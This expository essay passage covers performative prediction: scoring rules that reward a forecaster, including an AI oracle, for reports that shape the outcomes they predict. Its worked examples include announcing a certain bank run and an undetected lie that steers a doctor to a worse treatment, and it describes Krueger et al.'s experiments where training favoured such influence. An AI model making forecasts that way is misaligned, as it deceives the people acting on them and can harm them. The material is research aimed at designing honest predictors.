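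A betting market doesn't reveal the chance to these people either. Prices reflect an average that gives rich people's credences more weight, while the chance depends on the unweighted average. Bouchaud and Farmer also report that lucky bets make wealth very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.7 (0 is perfect equality, and 1 is one person owning everything). Toda (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality*, shows that Bouchaud and Farmer averaged each family line's wealth over many dates before calculating the coefficient, which is 0.883 for a single date. His correction doesn't affect their model of belief.

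FixDT would be little use to anyone in this population. One person's credence barely changes the average, so she has almost no influence on the chance of an optimistic column. Everybody could have an accurate credence while public opinion stayed at a fixed point that they all disliked.

### Why should the belief have to be accurate?

A broadcaster has more influence. In an example of Demski's, a news network forecasts how many banks will suffer runs each week, and its forecasts help cause them. The network follows FixDT, so it reports only forecasts it expects to be accurate, and among those it picks the one with the fewest runs. But each week brings about 5% more runs than it forecast. If the network uses each week's total as its next forecast, a forecast of 100 runs leads to 105, then 110, and the number doubles within 15 weeks. A forecast of no runs would have been accurate, but it is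 a repelling fixed point, so forecasts that start slightly above zero move further away from it.

The executives ask reporters to cut every honest forecast by 10%. On the same assumptions, the published number now falls by 5.5% a week. Demski objects that viewers may notice the cut and add the 10% back, which would undo its effect. Demski also questions why the numbers should count as probabilities if the network no longer tries to make them accurate.

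The second objection might not trouble the executives, who want fewer bank runs. If an agent may choose between accurate beliefs by their consequences, why not choose between all beliefs that way? The robot with the backwards motor would do twice as well with a credence of 0 as it does with 1/2. Let's call it wishful choice when an agent adopts whichever credence has the best effects, accurate or not.

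An agent that chooses its beliefs wishfully still needs an accurate view of what holding each belief would do. To recognise that a credence of 0 would raise its arm, the robot needs the right map b from credences to chances. *My Kind of Pragmatism*, a forum post, argues more generally that to judge whether a belief is useful, we need a background model of the world in which to imagine holding it. According to the post, most pragmatists deny that this model is a separate part of the mind with a non-practical justification. Even so, the argument supports accuracy only for the map, because the robot could use an accurate map to choose an inaccurate credence.

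A more direct defence of accuracy is that inaccurate credences lead to bad decisions. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses this idea to explain where measures of accuracy come from. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it costs her 1 if it rains and 2 if it doesn't. Leaving it at home costs her 4 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If her credence in rain is x, she should take it when

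x + 2(1 − x) < 4x,

which means when x is above 2/5. For this decision, all that matters is which side of 2/5 her credence is on.

She will face other decisions about rain with other thresholds, and she doesn't yet know which. Let m(q) be how likely she is to face a decision with threshold q, multiplied by how much she expects to be at stake in it. Averaged over all these decisions, the expected loss from having credence x is

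∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq if it rains, and

∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq if it doesn't.

If m(q) is always 2, these equal (1 − x)² and x², the two values of the Brier score. M. J. Schervish's 1989 theorem implies that a score built this way is strictly proper whenever m is positive almost everywhere. Levinstein concludes that the right measure depends on the decisions a person expects to face. For example, someone deciding whether to insure her house should care about the difference between a 0.01 and a 0.0001 chance of fire, but that difference barely changes the Brier score.

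This is an attractive explanation of why practical people should want accurate credences about the weather. But Levinstein assumes that a person's credences don't affect the events they are about, whereas the robot's do. We can extend his method by adding the value of the arm going up and subtracting the expected loss from the robot's other decisions. Suppose this loss equals the Brier score.

| | Rain, with a fixed chance of 0.3 | Motor the right way round | Motor backwards |
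|---|---|---|---|
| Wishful choice | Any credence | 1 | 0 |
| FixDT | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wishful choice minus losses from other decisions | 0.3 | 1 | About 0.04 |

With the motor backwards, the robot does best to be badly wrong about its arm and accept a few poor decisions elsewhere. If those other decisions mattered 100 times as much, its best credence would rise to about 0.48. It would never reach 1/2, because close to 1/2 a small change in credence has a noticeable effect on the arm and almost none on the Brier score. This approach lets the robot trade accuracy for other goods, so it doesn't justify the epistemic constraint.

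A better argument for the constraint comes from what it would take to break it. Suppose the robot plans to adopt a credence of 0 so that its arm will go up. It makes this plan because it expects that carrying it out will raise the arm. But if it expects that, its credence isn't 0, and a motor that responds to what the robot really expects will leave the arm down. The plan works only if the motor responds to some other number, which the robot can set to 0 while expecting the arm to rise. That number would be a command, much like the one the engineer could send.

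Whether the motor responds to the command or the opinion depends on its design, and for people it may depend on the case. The man on Price's plank can choose a steadying thought entirely for its effects, but only if it works without his believing it. If only real confidence would steady him, he can't separate the command from the opinion so easily.

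## What does rewarding a predictor for accuracy lead it to report?

A forecaster can separate what she announces from what she believes more easily than the man on the plank can. Her readers respond only to the number she announces, so she can choose it for its effects. People who buy forecasts try to prevent this by paying for accuracy. Some AI safety researchers similarly hope that developers could prevent it in oracles, systems that only answer questions, by training them on scores for the accuracy of their predictions.

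A scoring rule sets a forecaster's reward or penalty based on her forecast and the outcome. Strictly proper rules, such as the Brier score, reward her for reporting her real credence. The logarithmic score, which penalizes her more the lower the probability she gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. Developers train large language models with a version of it.

Both rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. When readers react to the forecast, changing it changes both the outcome and how well the forecast fits that outcome.

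### A false forecast with a better score

Suppose some voters like to back a winner. If a pollster announces that a candidate will win with probability p, her chance of winning becomes 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.6, so that is the only forecast that would be correct once he had announced it. His expected Brier score is

(0.3 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.7 − 0.5p)p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The expected score falls as the forecast p rises, and lower scores are better, so he does best by announcing the highest number he can. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 1, even though he knows that the candidate's chance will then be only 0.8.

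We can see why by splitting the score in two. If f is the chance that the forecast p produces, the expected score is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the election is.

| Forecast | Chance it produces | Error | Unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
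| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

When the pollster announces a certain win, he accepts a small error in return for an election that is easier to predict. The logarithmic score would stop him from claiming certainty, because his penalty would be infinite if the candidate then lost. But the forecast that scores best would still be dishonest, since announcing about 0.82 would give the candidate a chance of about 0.71.

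### How far the best report is from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this is the normal case. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once she has made it, so the honest forecasts are exactly the fixed points. They assume that she knows the response function and that the person who pays her doesn't.

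The pollster's example shows the main idea of their proof. If he raises his forecast from 0.6 to 0.61, the actual chance rises to 0.605. His error of 0.005 lowers his expected score by 0.000025, because the score squares it, but the election also becomes more predictable, which raises his expected score by about 0.001. Near a fixed point, the penalty for a tiny lie is negligible compared with the gain, unless the gain also vanishes. With the Brier score, that happens only if the response function is flat at the fixed point or the fixed point is exactly 1/2. Alice's promotion is one of these exceptions because its only fixed point is 1/2, so she would do best by reporting honestly.

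Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general result for smooth scoring rules and any number of outcomes. If we pick a response function at random from a broad family of smooth functions, there is zero probability that a forecast strictly between the extremes is both honest and best-scoring. The result doesn't depend on the forecaster having much influence, though the size of her error does. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the gap between her best forecast and the true chance is at most

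(steepest slope of the response function) × (distance of the forecast from 1/2).

Therefore, if changing the forecast never changes the chance of the event by more than a tenth of that amount, her best report is off by at most 0.05. The pollster's slope is 0.5, so the bound at a forecast of 1 is 0.25, and the actual error is 0.2.

With only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as we like, provided we know a limit on the slope. If the penalty for a small error grows in proportion to e^(Kp), where p is the forecast, the best report is off by at most the slope divided by K. To keep the pollster within 0.01 of the truth, K would have to be 50. The penalty for a small error near 2/3 would then be over 4,000 times the penalty for the same error near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the penalties vary enormously under every rule that achieves such accuracy.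 A human expert would have little reason to take care over forecasts where the penalties were low, and an AI model trained this way might predict badly there.

No such repair exists for three or more outcomes. When the forecaster's influence is small, under any proper scoring rule, some response functions make the best report wrong by an amount at least roughly proportional to that influence.

To see how large the errors might be, they generated 1,000 random linear response functions with five outcomes and looked for the report with the best Brier score. They abandoned 52 cases that took too long to compute. In the others, the average distance between the report and the true distribution was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. The forecaster's influence correlated only weakly with her error, and the position of the fixed point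 mattered more. Real audiences may not react like random linear functions, so these figures mainly show that large errors don't require a contrived case.

### Forecasting a bank run

A response function can also have several fixed points, which gives a forecaster a choice even among honest reports. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run becomes

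f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct.

The expected Brier score is 0.09 at 0.1 and at 0.9, and 0.24 at 0.6. The score would therefore give an AI that reported only fixed points no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance. Worse, an AI that simply maximised its accuracy would announce that a run was certain, because this would raise the chance to about 0.95 and give an expected score of 0.054, the best available. The score doesn't favour bank runs as such, but a run is very easy to predict once the newspaper has announced it.

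The exponential rule would bring the AI close to a fixed point, but it would also make the AI prefer either the highest or the lowest one, depending on how we set up the rule. Choosing the version that favours 0.1 would be good for the bank, but it would give the AI an incentive to bring about one outcome rather than another, which the designers of oracles hoped to avoid.

### Retraining instead of maximising

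Most organisations don't calculate how people will react to a forecast. When their model stops fitting the data, they retrain it on newer data. If the pollster did this after announcing 1, he would see candidates win 80% of the time and announce 0.8. That would lower the chance to 0.7, announcing 0.7 would lower it to 0.65, and so on towards the honest forecast of 0.6.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distinction between stable and optimal predictions, which Perdomo later applied to calibration. Retraining is a way of searching for a stable model, because it treats the latest data as fixed when choosing the next model. For the pollster, a forecast of 0.6 is stable because no other forecast would better fit the elections that result from announcing 0.6. The optimal forecast is 1, because no other forecast would score better once we count each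 forecast's own effects. With a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, so Oesterheld and colleagues recommend aiming for stability if we want honesty.

Retraining doesn't always converge. For a single forecast and squared error, Perdomo and colleagues' theorem guarantees convergence if the slope of the response function stays below 1. The general theorem requires that the loss be smooth and curve upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount, and that the model's influence be small enough. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. For example, if the response function has a jump like the one in Caie's case, the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

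In the bank example, retraining leads to a forecast of 0.1 if the first forecast is below 0.6, and to 0.9 if it is above 0.6. Because the first forecast determines the result, rather than a search for the best score, the AI has no incentive to cause a run. But this doesn't protect the bank from an unlucky first forecast.

Researchers in this field haven't generally treated stability as the final goal. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together if influence is weak and the loss is well behaved. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic stress that a stable model can do much worse than an optimal one, and develop methods for finding the optimum directly. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) similarly describes the field as a search for models that work well on the data they produce.

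Whether we should want an optimal model depends on what the loss measures. Suppose a bank responds to a high forecast of default by charging a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank's loss is the money it fails to get back, it has good reason to take that effect into account. But if the loss measures only forecasting error, taking the effect into account could lead the bank to push doubtful borrowers into default so that it can predict the outcome confidently.

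### Would a trained predictor do this?

Scoring a system for accuracy doesn't by itself make it look for ways to influence the world. A language model trained on existing text can't improve its score by changing that text. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes several ways the problem could arise even if nobody deliberately trains a model on the effects of its predictions. The model might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score, or developers and markets might keep the systems whose predictions happened to make the world more predictable.

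Much of the early discussion took place on internet forums. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, an index of posts dating back to 2010, lists Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, an October 2019 story about an imaginary prediction machine. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, posted the following month, argues that such a machine could reach a fixed point without understanding itself. Suppose its operators keep asking the same question, and each time it treats its last answer as another fact about the world. Its answers may keep changing until it reaches one that it then repeats. This process is much like retraining, and it doesn't require the machine to aim for a better score.

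In one test from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had a simple learning system predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict in the next round. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its current error, almost never took advantage of this.

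The result changed when the researchers kept the same measure of accuracy but added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. Large populations often came to guess above 0.5, because a learner that had made a bad guess earlier faced an easier task when scores were compared and so was more likely to survive.

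In another test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gained it half a point immediately but lost it a whole point in the next round. An agent built to care only about the current round should always defect. Yet agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each act from past rewards, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five, even without a population. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it was usually cooperating again when the reward for its earlier cooperation arrived. This resembles evidential reasoning in Newcomb's problem, which favors taking one box because people who do so tend to find the million.

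Krueger and colleagues could largely prevent both kinds of behaviour by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. But this didn't work in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training predicted readers' clicks more accurately and also sped up changes in readers' interests and in which readers stayed. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so it can't show how large they are for real readers. The experiments give good evidence that how we train a predictor can matter as much as the score we give it.

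A brief search found no comparable test on trained language models from 2025 or 2026. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses interventions to detect whether predictions change outcomes, not whether a model has learned to exploit such changes.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to keep the incentive out of training. Their predictor would learn only from a fixed body of data, and the effects of its answers would never influence how developers adjusted it or which version they kept. It could still forecast what its own answers would cause. They argue that, under certain assumptions, training would be very unlikely to produce a predictor that caused serious harm through many coordinated errors. They give only a list of requirements for how the data should be prepared, so nobody can yet test the argument on a finished system.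 Even without the incentive, a predictor would need some way to choose among several forecasts that would each come true if it gave them.

### Asking about a world without the answer

One way to avoid the problem is to ask the predictor how likely an event would be if nobody ever read its answer. The answer then has no effect on the world it describes, so the predictor gains nothing by distorting it.

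Jobst Heitzig objects to this in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, using the startup founder whose oracle could correctly announce 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. In Heitzig's version, the company's chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. But if the oracle announces 0.4, investors react and the chance falls to about 0.31. The answer would have been correct if nobody had read it, but it is wrong once the founder does.

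This objection is strong if the founder wants to know what will happen to her company. It is weaker if she is deciding whether to publish a forecast, because she would then want to compare the 0.4 with what would happen if she published one. Counterfactual answers help measure a forecast's effect, but they can't replace a forecast that people will act on.

### Forecasting each option separately

Boeken and colleagues study forecasts conditional on how people respond. Suppose that a government will impose social distancing if and only if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 1/2, and that distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be correct. But a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, and both claims hold whatever the government does.

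This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. If a gloomy forecast also led people to stay at home voluntarily, even the forecast for a country without distancing would change the outcome it predicts. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if all we know is which things can influence which, we can guarantee a correct conditional forecast only when the decision blocks every other route from forecast to outcome.

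The forecaster may still have a reason to lie, because we can check only the forecast for the option that someone chose. Suppose one treatment succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and a doctor will choose whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.5 and 0.25, the doctor chooses the better treatment, and the expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the better treatment, the doctor chooses the worse one. The forecast of 0.25 for that treatment is correct, and its expected score is about 0.19. The lie improves the forecaster's score and goes undetected, but it halves the patient's chance of recovery.

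Boeken and colleagues suggest two solutions. One is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be too small to make up for a worse decision, so whoever sets it needs to know the smallest difference that choosing another option could make to the outcome. In the treatment example, the forecaster would then want the doctor to choose the better treatment. This seems sensible for a human adviser, but it deliberately gives the predictor a stake in the outcome.

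Their other solution is to penalise only the forecast's error and ignore how unpredictable the outcome was. For the pollster, that means keeping the first term of the score, (p − f)², and dropping the second. His forecast of 0.6 then has a penalty of 0, while a forecast of 1 has a penalty of 0.04, so he does best by being honest. We don't know the chance f, but we can estimate the penalty if the same forecast applies to n similar cases. If the event happens in a share h of them, the estimate is

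(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1),

where the second part corrects for the luck in h. On average this is exactly right, even with only two cases.

This seems the most direct way to fix the scores in this section, but it needs repeated outcomes, so it is little help with a single election. It also gives every fixed point a penalty of zero, so it doesn't determine whether the newspaper's AI should forecast a bank run at 0.1 or at 0.9.

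*Joint Scoring Rules* describes a different approach, in which several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one can gain only what the others lose. No forecaster then gains an advantage by making an outcome easier for everyone to predict.

### Reporting a set of answers

These scores leave the oracle free to choose between 0.1 and 0.9, and Heitzig worries that it could learn to use that choice for its own purposes. He therefore proposes that it report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. He doesn't mind that the oracle influences the founder's company, since people ask for forecasts in order to act on them.

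Heitzig assumes that readers may narrow down the announced set and act on any part of it, and he requires the set to contain exactly the chances that could result. Requiring it only to contain the chance that does result would be too weak. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} would both pass, so the oracle would still have to choose between them, and the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 would pass whatever the result. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that there is a smallest set meeting Heitzig's requirement, because adding members to a set can only add to the ways readers might respond. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, it doesn't require the response to be continuous.

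For the founder, we can build the set up step by step:

1. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance of success is 0.4, so 0.4 belongs in the set.
2. If readers act on 0.4, the chance is about 0.31, so that belongs too.
3. If they act on 0.31 alone, the chance is about 0.23, and if they act on both numbers, it is about 0.27.

The process continues down to 0.1 and ends with a set containing every probability from 0.1 to about 0.26 and scattered values up to 0.4. The gaps arise because Heitzig assumes that a wide range of answers unsettles investors and pulls the chance back towards 0.4. Without that pull, and if the oracle could report only intervals, its answer would be 0.1 to 0.4. When a forecast has no influence on the outcome, the set shrinks to a single number, the ordinary probability.

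The set leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although both would come true if the oracle announced them. Starting from 0.4, investors' reactions never carry the chance past the unstable point at 0.8. Heitzig also offers a version that must include every single-number forecast that would come true, which gives 0.1 to 0.9. He leaves open which version is better. Another open problem is how the oracle could learn what would happen after answers it never gives, since anyone can observe only what follows the answer it announces.

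Either rule takes the choice away from the oracle, but the company's prospects still depend on which rule is used. Under Heitzig's formula for how investors react, announcing the smallest set gives the founder about a 0.22 chance of success, and announcing the wider one gives her about 0.41. Announcing 0.9 would have raised her chance to 0.9, so that forecast would also have been correct. FixDT would select it for an agent that wanted the company to succeed, but an oracle with no goals has no reason to prefer it.
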